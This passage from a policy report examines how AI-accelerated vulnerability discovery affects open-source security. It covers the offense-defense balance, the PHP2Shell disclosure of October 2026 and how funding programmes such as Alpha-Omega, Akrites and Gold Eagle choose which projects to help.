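| Old C code that rarely changes | An audit, because fixed flaws stay fixed | Someone must have time to fix them |
| C or C++ code that changes often | Continuous fuzzing, and a memory-safe language for new parts | The project has to maintain two languages |
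| Small C library with predictable output and good tests | Translation into a memory-safe language | Review, and persuading users to switch |
| Already in a memory-safe language | An audit with a threat model, and removal of risky features | Logic errors are hard to detect automatically |
| No maintainer with time to spare | Isolation by the products that use it | Each product has to repeat the work |
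| Very little code but many dependents | Account and release security | A trusted insider can still do harm |

A component such as the text parser can have several of these features. The clinic could isolate the parser straight away, while the maintainer gets help with an audit. Translating the parser into another language might remove its memory errors for good, but it would take longer. Many users would still be running the C version when the translation was finished. Attackers can search that version for flaws in the meantime, so it still needs fixes even if a replacement is planned.

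## Does faster discovery on both sides favour defenders?

Faster discovery will probably favour defenders eventually, at least where users install fixes promptly. Before then, it can help attackers more than defenders, and people who never update may not benefit.

### Speeding up defence first

In a 2002 paper on risks to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that anyone could stop a profitable technology for good, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

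Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, proposed a similar idea, centred on defence, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for "decentralised" or "differential". He wants to speed up cyber defence, among other fields, and prefers protection that doesn't rely on a central authority to decide who deserves it.

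For open-source software, differential defensive acceleration means speeding up protective uses of AI ahead of harmful ones. The two are hard to separate because the same model can find a flaw for a maintainer or an attacker. Defenders therefore need to get this ability before attackers do, or get fixes installed before attackers can exploit the flaws.

### What happens when both sides search harder?

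In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled cyberattacks in which both sides search the same software for flaws, and an attacker gets in by finding one that the defender has missed. They concluded that extra investment by both sides favours attackers when both invest little, and defenders once both invest a lot.

A simplified version shows why. If a program has n flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each with probability d, then

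```
chance of a successful attack = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))ⁿ
```

Suppose that the text parser in the invented case has ten flaws and that both sides are equally good at finding them. The last column adds something the model leaves out, a user who never installs a fix:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance against users who install every fix | Attacker's chance against users who never update |
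|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 65% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% |
| 90% | 61% | over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | over 99% |

When both sides find few flaws, the attacker rarely has one to use. When both find half, the attacker almost certainly knows of at least one that the defender missed, but when both find nearly all of them, the attacker knows of very few that the defender missed. Users who never update don't receive the defender's fixes, so their risk rises as attackers find more flaws and doesn't fall again.

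The result assumes that the number of flaws is fixed, but developers keep adding new ones. It also assumes that every flaw the defender finds is fixed and the fix installed at once, which is far from true of the findings described earlier. The simplified version also treats the two searches as independent. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first.

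Equal ability is also an assumption, and a head start changes the numbers a great deal. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker only 10%, the attacker's chance of success is 10%. Once the attacker also finds 90%, that chance rises to 61%, and the defender has to find 99% to bring it down to 9%. A head start therefore gives defenders time, which they have to use to get fixes installed.

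It is hard to tell where real software is on this curve. If two searchers are equally good, the turning point comes when each also finds half of the flaws the other finds. Bagnall estimates this overlap at about a third for Samba, the file-sharing program, which would put Samba somewhat before that point. But a project's defenders include everyone who reports flaws to it, so the project may be further along the curve than it would be with only one searcher on each side.

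### The case for defenders

Developers can search their code for flaws before anyone else runs it. OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that its researchers reported five exploitable flaws in part of the Chrome browser, three of which were found and fixed within days of entering the code. Attackers have little chance to exploit a flaw that is fixed before most users receive it. Anthropic expects models like Claude Mythos Preview to make this routine eventually, but warns of a risky period first, while people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts a similar pattern.

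Defenders can also work with maintainers. Anyone can read open-source code, but only defenders can ask its author what it is supposed to do or agree with them on a fix. Each Patch the Planet project begins with a discussion of where the maintainers want help. OpenAI also gives participating projects credits for its models so they can continue the work afterwards.

The strongest argument that faster discovery favours defenders is probably that one fix can protect everyone who installs it, while attackers have to break into systems one at a time or build something that works on many. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into products, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found. According to OpenAI, the fix led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, and nobody successfully attacked the browser at the contest.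 OpenAI has an interest in telling this story, and Firefox is a favourable case because it updates itself on most people's computers. Still, if the account is right, one fix spoiled months of work by several skilled teams.

### Staged access to the strongest models

AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before the public can, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. By May 2026, the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic said it limited access because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. It said it would release models of this class generally once it had better safeguards.

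OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relies more on identity checks. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. Those accepted can do security work that the ordinary safeguards might block. Anthropic has a similar scheme for security professionals who use its public models. Checking identities gives many more defenders access than choosing 50 partners does, but it also gives a patient attacker more chances to obtain it.

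One objection is that staged access helps organisations that already have security staff. There are only fifty partners, while thousands of packages have a single maintainer. Anthropic's scans of open-source code reach some of these projects, but their maintainers may not have time to act on the findings.

The head start may also be short. Anthropic said in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Inexpensive models can already find many of the flaws that stronger ones found. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports that attackers get around access rules by using cheap open models or buying access from illegal resellers.

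Staged access also lets a private company decide which organisations count as legitimate defenders, and some of those organisations are its customers or its competitors' customers. This fits Bostrom's principle well but fits poorly with Buterin's preference for decentralised protection. Staged access leaves out firms in countries such as China and Russia, even though people elsewhere use their software.

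These are good reasons to widen access, but they don't show that releasing the model to everyone on the same day would have been better. In Mosk's data, the large organisations with early access disclosed more flaws without suffering more attacks.

### The case for attackers

AI can help attackers compare a fixed version with the old one and work out where the flaw was, which leaves users less time to install the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy before a release, protect users less than they used to, and that projects need to produce and release fixes faster.

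Suppose that the text parser's maintainer publishes a fix, and that attackers used to need 20 days to work out an attack from it but now need one:

| Product | Days until it has the fix | Days at risk if attackers need 20 days | Days at risk if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking system | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Online shop | 30 | 10 | 29 |
| Payroll program | 400 | 380 | 399 |

Faster attackers add 19 days of exposure for both the shop and the payroll program. This matters most for the shop, whose monthly updates used to be almost good enough. The payroll program was already exposed for over a year, mainly because it is slow to update, and cutting that delay from 400 days to 100 would help far more than slowing the attackers down again.

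Sometimes a fix never reaches users. Many projects support several versions at once, so a maintainer has to copy each fix from the main code into every supported release, which is called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca, describes popular projects that had fixed serious flaws in their main code but not in their latest release. Users who had installed every update were still vulnerable, and anyone could read the fix in the main code.

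Nisimi says the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a security flaw. But backporting is largely manual, and small teams tend to put features first. Some had set up automation for it and then didn't use it. He says he has found thousands of gaps, though the figure is rough and his employer sells security products. Even a few hundred would be worrying, because most statistics on upstream fixes would count a project with such a gap as having fixed the flaw.

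Embargoes can also fail through ordinary leaks, because a flaw in widely used software may require dozens of companies to prepare at once, and any of them can disclose it early. The PHP emergency is the best recent example.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language run by an open-source program of the same name. In October 2026 the PHP project fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run code on a web server.

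The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first signs to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed a problem in how PHP handles running out of memory, but nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but each might break existing websites, create a new weakness or require changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

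Two years later, AI tools helped researchers show how dangerous the problem was. Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July as part of Patch the Planet. On 11 August it reported a way to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz, another security company, reported another line of attack on 24 August. Because three groups had found the problem within two weeks, the foundation could hardly assume that attackers would miss it.

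The fix took 71 days from Calif's report to the public release. People worked on it full time, and eventually through weekends, which the foundation says would have been impossible without its funding. Since July the security team had also published 15 CVE records and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Meanwhile the foundation shared the fix privately with large web hosts and distributors so they could protect as many sites as possible on the first day.

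The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers began circulating online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. The foundation moved the release forward a day, to 21 October, but could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the advance notice in which the project told users to prepare and reserved the right to release even earlier.

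Early on 21 October, Chainguard, one of the distributors that had received the fix in advance, gave it to its customers before the agreed time. The foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up and that the decision was wrong.

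Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That makes Lorenc's worry more reasonable, whatever he knew at the time. But one distributor acting alone protected its own customers by increasing the risk to everyone else. A few hours' notice to the foundation might have allowed a joint release.

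The release led companies and governments to take hundreds of websites offline. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm that they had it. Defenders had much the same trouble with Log4j in 2021.

Attackers tried hard and mostly failed. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 addresses sending attack requests over five days. The company also blocked requests from 17 addresses before the CVE records were public. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, yet it too found no mass exploitation.

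By 26 October, Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to break into, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. No real victim was publicly known. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. Trail of Bits had built an attack that its chief executive said worked reliably on ordinary servers, and had kept it private. Reliable attacks were therefore possible, but few people seem to have been able to build one that week.

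Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, gives much of the credit to the private preparation with large hosts and some to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of known victims can't settle that question, because we would expect it whether the danger had been exaggerated or the rush to update had worked.

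Another flaw became public two days after the October release, but PHP did not announce a fix for it until mid-November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which remained because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Operators who had rushed to update in October had to update again four weeks later.

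Many PHP systems were already out of date when the emergency began. VirusTotal, a Google service, counted 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) used versions so old that the project no longer fixes them, and only 85,000 had been running the latest release available before the emergency. The count includes every PHP system VirusTotal could detect, not only those confirmed to be vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix.

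### What the autumn's attacks can show

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using AI agents with software written for testing an organisation's defences, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do.

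This evidence shows that AI helps attackers use old weaknesses against organisations that haven't dealt with them, but it shows hardly anything about whether attackers or defenders are finding new flaws faster. The pattern also might not last. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in early December, warns that progress in the strongest models changes the risk for every organisation.

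Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate. People suspect that many of the breaches involved AI. PHP2Shell is unlikely to explain them, because the period ended the day before Amazon first recorded an attempt to use it. However, a single break-in at a company that serves many others can lead all of them to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports. The reports also exclude attacks that defenders stopped.

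On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The timing matches the British and Japanese accounts, which makes a real increase more likely. But from a warning about targets, we can't tell how often the attackers succeed or whether better open-source code would have stopped them.

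Attackers exploit 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck, and Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that this share has stayed about the same. Because the number of recorded flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too, from about 700 to 1,400. Mosk found no such increase among organisations with early access to Mythos Preview. This is only a hint that early access helped them, because the two sets of figures cover different periods and count exploitation differently.

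The 1.4% is also a share of flaws, not of victims, and it excludes any attacks that went unnoticed. One flaw in a widely used component can do more damage than a hundred in products few people use.

None of this shows that either side has gained a lasting advantage. Attackers did more in the autumn, mostly with weaknesses that defenders already knew how to remove. In the one large test involving a newly discovered flaw, defenders found and fixed the flaw and protected many of the biggest hosts before attackers could use it widely. But they had ten weeks to prepare, and the flaw was hard to exploit.

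### Should slowly updated components come first?

Scheduling is one reason to start early on components that users update slowly. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have anything similar. The web framework needs two months for an audit and fix, and one more for most users to install it. The text parser also needs two months for an audit and fix, but then four more for most users to install it. Defenders can wait up to three months to start on the framework, but they have to start on the parser straight away.

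Publishing the parser's fix early exposes users who haven't installed it yet, but while attackers still have weaker tools. If defenders wait, the same users will face the same four-month delay when attackers are better equipped. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's NCSC, warns of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and says that years of buying "tech on the cheap" have left old weaknesses for AI to find. On that timeline, a fix that takes three years to reach a power station could arrive after the attacks have begun.

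Rescorla's formula weighs against an early start on slowly updated components when attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves, because slow updates make publishing any single fix riskier. As AI makes attackers more likely to find the same flaws, publishing becomes the better choice for more of these components, and the argument for starting early gets stronger.

Both arguments depend on the fix eventually arriving. For the PHP servers on unsupported versions, another audit might only give attackers more information. Money would do more good there if it paid for moving people to supported versions or backporting the most serious fixes. Researchers who notified owners of servers vulnerable to Heartbleed found that contacting operators also works. Anthropic advises developers to make updates as easy as possible and to be more persistent with users on vulnerable versions. It also recommends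 protections that work without any particular fix, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login.

The reason for the delay therefore matters as much as its length. If the maintainer forgets to copy fixes into older releases, the project needs help with its release process. If users ignore updates, automatic installation may solve most of the problem. If they can't update because the component is inside a machine that nobody services, the product's maker has to isolate the component or replace the machine.

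None of the criticality rankings described earlier measures how quickly fixes reach users. Census II comes closest because it includes lists that count each version separately. With such counts from several dates, a funder could estimate how long a component's users take to move to a new version, and order the audits accordingly.

The best time to audit a component that goes into long-lived equipment is before the manufacturer chooses a version. Suppose the text parser is going into a hospital scanner that will run for 15 years without updates. If the maintainer fixes a flaw a month before the manufacturer copies the code, the scanner will never contain it, but a flaw fixed a month after copying may stay in the scanner until the hospital throws it away.

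## How do current programmes choose which projects to help?

Most current programmes wait for maintainers to apply, respond to reports of flaws, or concentrate on software that their members and customers use. Few work through a published list of critical components, so a widely used library can get no help from any programme.

| Programme | Who pays | What it provides | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
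| Alpha-Omega | Technology companies and the bank Citi | Grants, audits and expert help | Maintainers apply, and its team looks for the largest security benefit |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | GitHub and other sponsors | Money and security training | Maintainers apply, and GitHub selects |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | German government | Paid contracts for agreed work | Maintainers apply, and the agency judges by published criteria |
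| Defender Advantage Fund | Anthropic | Money, partly for safer designs | Unclear |
| Akrites | Member organisations and Alpha-Omega | Checked reports, fixes and a fallback maintainer | Reports of flaws in "critical" software |
| Gold Eagle | US government | Checking and ranking of reports | How urgent each flaw is |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Tested fixes | Needs of Red Hat's business customers |
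| Athena | Chainguard and partners | Fixes | Probably flaws that partners find |

Several companies pay for more than one of these programmes. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all fund Alpha-Omega and are founding members of Akrites. If these companies overlook a component, having more programmes may not help it much.

### Alpha-Omega and its $12.5 million

Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation, began in February 2022, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Its name comes from the two halves of its original plan. Under "Alpha", experts would help selected critical projects with threat models, audits and fixes. Under "Omega", automated tools would search at least 10,000 widely deployed projects for critical vulnerabilities.

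In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and two of their subsidiaries. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers handle the large number of AI-generated reports of flaws. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, wants to bring AI security assistance to "hundreds of thousands of projects".

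Grants alone can't reach 200,000 projects. In 2025 Alpha-Omega invested $5.8 million in 14 critical projects, according to OpenSSF, an average of about $414,000 each. At that rate, $12.5 million would support about 30 projects. Split equally among all 200,000, it would give each $62.50. Most maintainers will therefore get shared tools or no help at all. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux maintainer, says in the announcement that grant funding alone won't solve the problem AI tools are causing.

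Maintainers apply to Alpha-Omega in quarterly rounds of 12 weeks. Alpha-Omega's *How to Apply* asks for a short form in the first month. In the second month, a team member helps suitable applicants write a full proposal. Projects need a recognised open-source licence, and the evaluation depends heavily on how much the money would improve security. The fund used to accept applications at any time, but says this led to "uneven funding distributions".

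Maintainers can see from the new timetable when they will get an answer. The criteria don't cover how the team would choose between a small improvement to a widely used component and a large improvement to one that few people use.

Some grants also go to organisations that serve many projects. Amazon credits Alpha-Omega with helping the Rust Foundation introduce Trusted Publishing, which lets developers release packages without keeping a long-lived password that a thief could steal. A grant like this can protect thousands of packages, including obscure ones whose maintainers would never apply, but it doesn't fix flaws in their code.

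### GitHub, Germany and Anthropic

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives smaller grants than Alpha-Omega. At its launch in November 2024, GitHub offered 125 projects $10,000 each and a three-week security course. The average Alpha-Omega project received 41 times as much money in 2025. Neither approach is obviously better. A volunteer who learns to write a threat model may use that skill for years, but $10,000 won't pay an engineer for long.

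GitHub also contributes to the $12.5 million, as it explains in *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, uses public money to pay developers under contract for work on basic components. Its recipients include curl and Log4j. The agency asks applicants how widely other software uses the component, how much important parts of society rely on it, and how badly it needs support. These criteria cover both importance and need, as the 2015 census did.

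Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund is worth $35 million, more than the total of about $20 million that Alpha-Omega had granted by March 2026. It isn't clear how Anthropic will divide the money among projects. Because the fund is so large, that choice could matter more than any ranking.

### Akrites pools engineers and reports

Akrites deals with individual flaws. The Linux Foundation launched it on 25 June 2026 with banks and AI, software and telecoms companies. According to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026), each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers. Alpha-Omega is providing the initial funding.

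The engineers are meant to collect reports, remove duplicates, check the rest, prepare fixes and coordinate publication. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, told Poireault in August that he had already received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates. He expected the main platform to start accepting automated reports in September.

The launch announcement describes the software Akrites will protect as "critical" and "widely used", but defines neither term. Members will probably strongly influence the choice, because their engineers do the work and know their employers' software best. The announcement says banks, hospitals and power grids depend on this software. The founding members include banks, but no hospital or power company.

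Akrites has the good goal of getting users to install fixes. Its founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, says they will measure success by this rather than by the number of fixes released. If they do, components whose updates are slow to reach users should get more attention from Akrites than from programmes that count accepted fixes.

### Who is the maintainer of last resort?

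When a critical package "has no active maintainer", Akrites offers to act as "maintainer of last resort" so that a fix to the latest version can still reach users. This offer led to an argument in July and August 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list where developers discuss flaws in open-source software. The thread was titled *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*. GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, had just cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30, and the person who had handled its security reports for six years was stepping down.

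Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, wrote that Akrites would take over any project that didn't fix flaws "fast enough". Yves-Alexis Perez, a Debian developer, asked where Akrites had said this. Schwartz also thought Akrites's wealthy backers should have paid maintainers years ago.

David Wheeler, who co-wrote the 2015 census and works for the Linux Foundation, replied that Schwartz was wrong. He quoted the announcement, which says that fixes go back to each project "on maintainers' terms" and limits the last-resort role to packages with no active maintainer. He added that he doesn't work on Akrites or speak for it.

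The quotation answers Schwartz but doesn't define "active". Sebastian Pipping, who maintains libexpat, asked for an official answer on how many weeks without a fix or any other activity would make a maintainer inactive. The people who ranked libexpat first in 2015 had thought it looked abandoned.

Kroah-Hartman suggested that Akrites might use the method in Nesbitt's *Weekend at Bernies* (2026). Nesbitt examined 5,874 code repositories behind the most-used packages in 16 package managers. He wanted to know whether anyone would respond to a report, so he didn't treat a lack of new code as proof that a project was dead.

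| Status | What happened in the past year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular changes to the code, or a release | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with authority closed an issue, accepted a change or made one | 20.2% |
| Dead | People filed issues or proposed changes and nobody with authority acted, or the owner has archived the project | 12.1% |
| Unknown | No activity, and nobody asked for anything | 18.9% |

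Suppose the text parser in the invented case goes a year without a release, but its maintainer closes one bug report in that time. Nesbitt would call the parser dormant, and under his method Akrites would have no reason to step in. If the maintainer ignored every report for a year, Nesbitt would call it dead. A year is a long wait when a serious flaw is already known, so Akrites may need a faster test for emergencies.

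Owners had formally archived 322 of the 713 dead repositories, but the other 391 still looked open to reports. For 243 repositories, people had proposed changes in the past year and nobody had accepted any. Across the whole set, dead or not, Nesbitt found 110 published advisories with no fixed version.

Once written, a fix still has to reach users. As with any fork, fixes from Akrites would reach them fastest if published under the old package name, but 1,414 of the dead or dormant packages each have just one account that can publish a new version.

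### A broader plan from Chainguard

Schwartz's fear applies more to the proposal in Chainguard's *The Maintainer of Last Resort*, which describes a service that would also step in when a maintainer is reachable but can't fix a flaw in time. Chainguard is a founding member of Akrites, but this is the company's own plan and doesn't set the rules for Akrites.

The service would make one official fork of the package, fix the flaw, publish a signed version and handle later security reports. A returning maintainer could take the project back after a review. Chainguard hasn't decided how long to wait before acting, but suggests the wait might depend on the severity of the flaw and the project's record of responding.

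Chainguard estimates that five engineers could handle 1,000 to 2,000 fixes a year for $2 million to $4 million, or $1,000 to $4,000 per fix. This assumes that most reports come with a usable fix and need a couple of hours of judgement each. If the engineers often had to write the fixes, they would manage only a few hundred a year. The company says both figures are guesses. Even 2,000 fixes a year would cover less than half of the 4,458 reported findings from Anthropic's scan that had no fix in November.

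According to the post, users are no worse off than before if the service falls behind, but everyone who trusts its releases is exposed at once if an attacker takes it over.

### Who controls the fix?

Some people on the list defended having a fallback. Demi Marie Obenour argued that companies need someone to guarantee fixes within a set time, which takes a team large enough for people to have days off. A lone maintainer can't promise that, even for good pay.

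Jacob Bachmeyer called this "a perfectly legitimate support model" and compared it to what Linux distributions already do, but he objected to Akrites naming itself general maintainer of last resort. He also pointed out that the campaign to get Jia Tan into xz-utils relied on complaints that nobody was maintaining the project. A clear, public test for inactivity would make that tactic harder to repeat, because the people complaining would have to show that reports had gone unanswered.

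Jeremy Stanley would prefer new contributors to take over boring everyday maintenance so that experienced project members have time for security. He said those members are often too busy to judge private reports, and that outside consultants lack the context to do it for them. His argument resembles the case for lending the text parser's maintainer a trusted engineer, but his approach takes longer to organise than a central team.

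Albert Veli worried that Akrites would duplicate the distros list, a private mailing list that gives Linux distributions early access to fixes. Alan Coopersmith answered that the distros list becomes involved only after a project has confirmed and fixed a flaw. Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, agreed and said Akrites intended to work with the existing process.

Perron also said that Akrites would involve maintainers early and normally have a patch ready "before any disclosure". Jan Schaumann asked whether those two promises conflict. If "disclosure" includes telling the maintainer, Akrites would write fixes without the person who knows the code best. Schaumann added that a clear description with a working reproducer is usually harder to produce than the fix. Stenberg's experience at curl supports this, since his team usually fixes flaws quickly once it has confirmed them.

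Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, questioned the secrecy, arguing that if AI models can find the same flaws for anyone, keeping the flaws confidential may only delay the fixes. Someone replied that this overrates the models, which still need guidance from a person who knows the project after they have found the easy flaws. Both may be right, since secrecy can still give useful time to fix a flaw that took an expert a month to find.

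### Lightwell and Athena

Akrites was one of at least five initiatives that companies and foundations announced within about two months, according to Poireault. Two others are openly commercial.

IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell in May with $5 billion in backing. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to serve the company's business customers where the package versions they use are at risk. Red Hat's *Strengthening open source defense layer* says the aim is to deliver verified, ready-to-use fixes. Customers often run older versions, so Lightwell may help some users whom Akrites' promise about latest versions doesn't cover.

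Chainguard announced Athena in June with the banks JPMorgan and BNY. Partners' own searches probably determine much of what Athena works on, since banks had come to Chainguard with flaws they couldn't fix. By mid-June, Athena had handled more than 20,000 findings and shipped over 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. "Shipped" may mean only that partners received the patches, not that the projects adopted them upstream.

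### Doubts about Gold Eagle, and the case for it

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 under an executive order from June. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists its members, including the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency. The members are supposed to coordinate searches for flaws, check the results and decide which fixes are most urgent.

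In August, CISA described the system more modestly. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that it sorts incoming reports, removes duplicates and passes suitable ones to VINCE, an existing platform for coordinated disclosure. CISA says the system will supplement private efforts, not replace them.

Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts about it a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather see CISA's lost staff and partnerships restored. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon University team that handles VINCE reports doesn't have enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a single store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. The same worry applies to Akrites,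 which is building its own platform on VINCE's software.

Cooperation is also in doubt, because researchers can still send their findings straight to maintainers and, as Moussouris pointed out, the government can only coordinate the people who take part. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said that getting industry to participate could be one of the biggest challenges. Several experts said the Treasury lacks the experience to lead this work, although large banks were among the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the government and most companies still lack the basic procedures for handling reports.

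The main argument for Gold Eagle is that a government has information no one else does. Intelligence agencies may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and could use that to tell maintainers which flaws to fix first and operators which fixes to install. In *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the law firm Wiley also sees value in having someone decide which findings need immediate action, because no organisation can investigate them all.

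The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could also help people who run old software by telling them about patches that other users sometimes write for versions a project no longer supports. Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well".

Some of these experts have interests at stake. Dan Lorenc, who praised the idea of telling people about fixes but thought checking reports was less necessary, runs the company behind Athena. Still, sceptics and supporters largely agree that Gold Eagle should concentrate on a few urgent flaws.

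### What each rule tends to miss

A criticality list lets outsiders see which projects qualify and complain about omissions. Anthropic's OSS Scanner partly relies on one, because it considers a project's Criticality Score. But a list misses any component that its makers didn't know about or their data didn't cover.

A simpler method is to set a popularity threshold. A programme might accept projects with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like, or a million downloads a month. Developers tend to star software they chose themselves, and none of the three teams in the invented case chose the text parser. Download counts can miss most of a library's users, as curl's did. The parser might therefore fail both tests, even though the web framework would easily pass either one.

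Applications bring in maintainers who know what their projects need and are willing to do the work. But nobody will apply on behalf of Nesbitt's 713 dead repositories, and exhausted maintainers may not apply either. A 15-hour application would take three-quarters of the time the parser's maintainer has for security each month. Well-organised projects can apply more easily, so choosing from applicants may favour the projects that least need help.

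Programmes that choose projects based on their members' needs should find many of the most important components, because large companies use much of the same software as everyone else. Log4j would almost certainly have qualified. These programmes are more likely to miss software used mainly by schools, clinics or small manufacturers. They may also miss components that members don't know they use, such as a parser several levels down in a product's dependencies.

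Experts can consider things that no score measures, such as whether a maintainer could cope with an audit, but they tend to favour software they know. OpenSSF's list leans towards internet servers, and a different group of experts might have chosen more banking or phone software.

Almost all of these programmes also act only when prompted, for example by an application, a report or a customer's request. The 18.9% of repositories that Nesbitt calls "unknown" have none of these prompts. Nobody has asked anything of them for a year, and people may not discover that no one is there to respond until the first serious report goes unanswered.

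### Do the programmes reach the most critical projects?

The programmes mostly publish figures about their own activity. Alpha-Omega describes its combination of grants and committed recipients as "a formula that worked" in its annual report, and the Linux Foundation's announcement lists more than 70 grants. Neither statement shows what share of the most critical projects the fund has reached.

Alpha-Omega funded 14 projects in 2025. Even if all of them were among the roughly 150 on OpenSSF's list, the fund would have covered only about 9% of the list that year. This figure understates the fund's reach if some of the money went to package registries or other organisations that protect many projects.

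Tsakpinis and colleagues compared funding schemes more systematically in their study of Python packages, but they didn't include any of the programmes in the table above.

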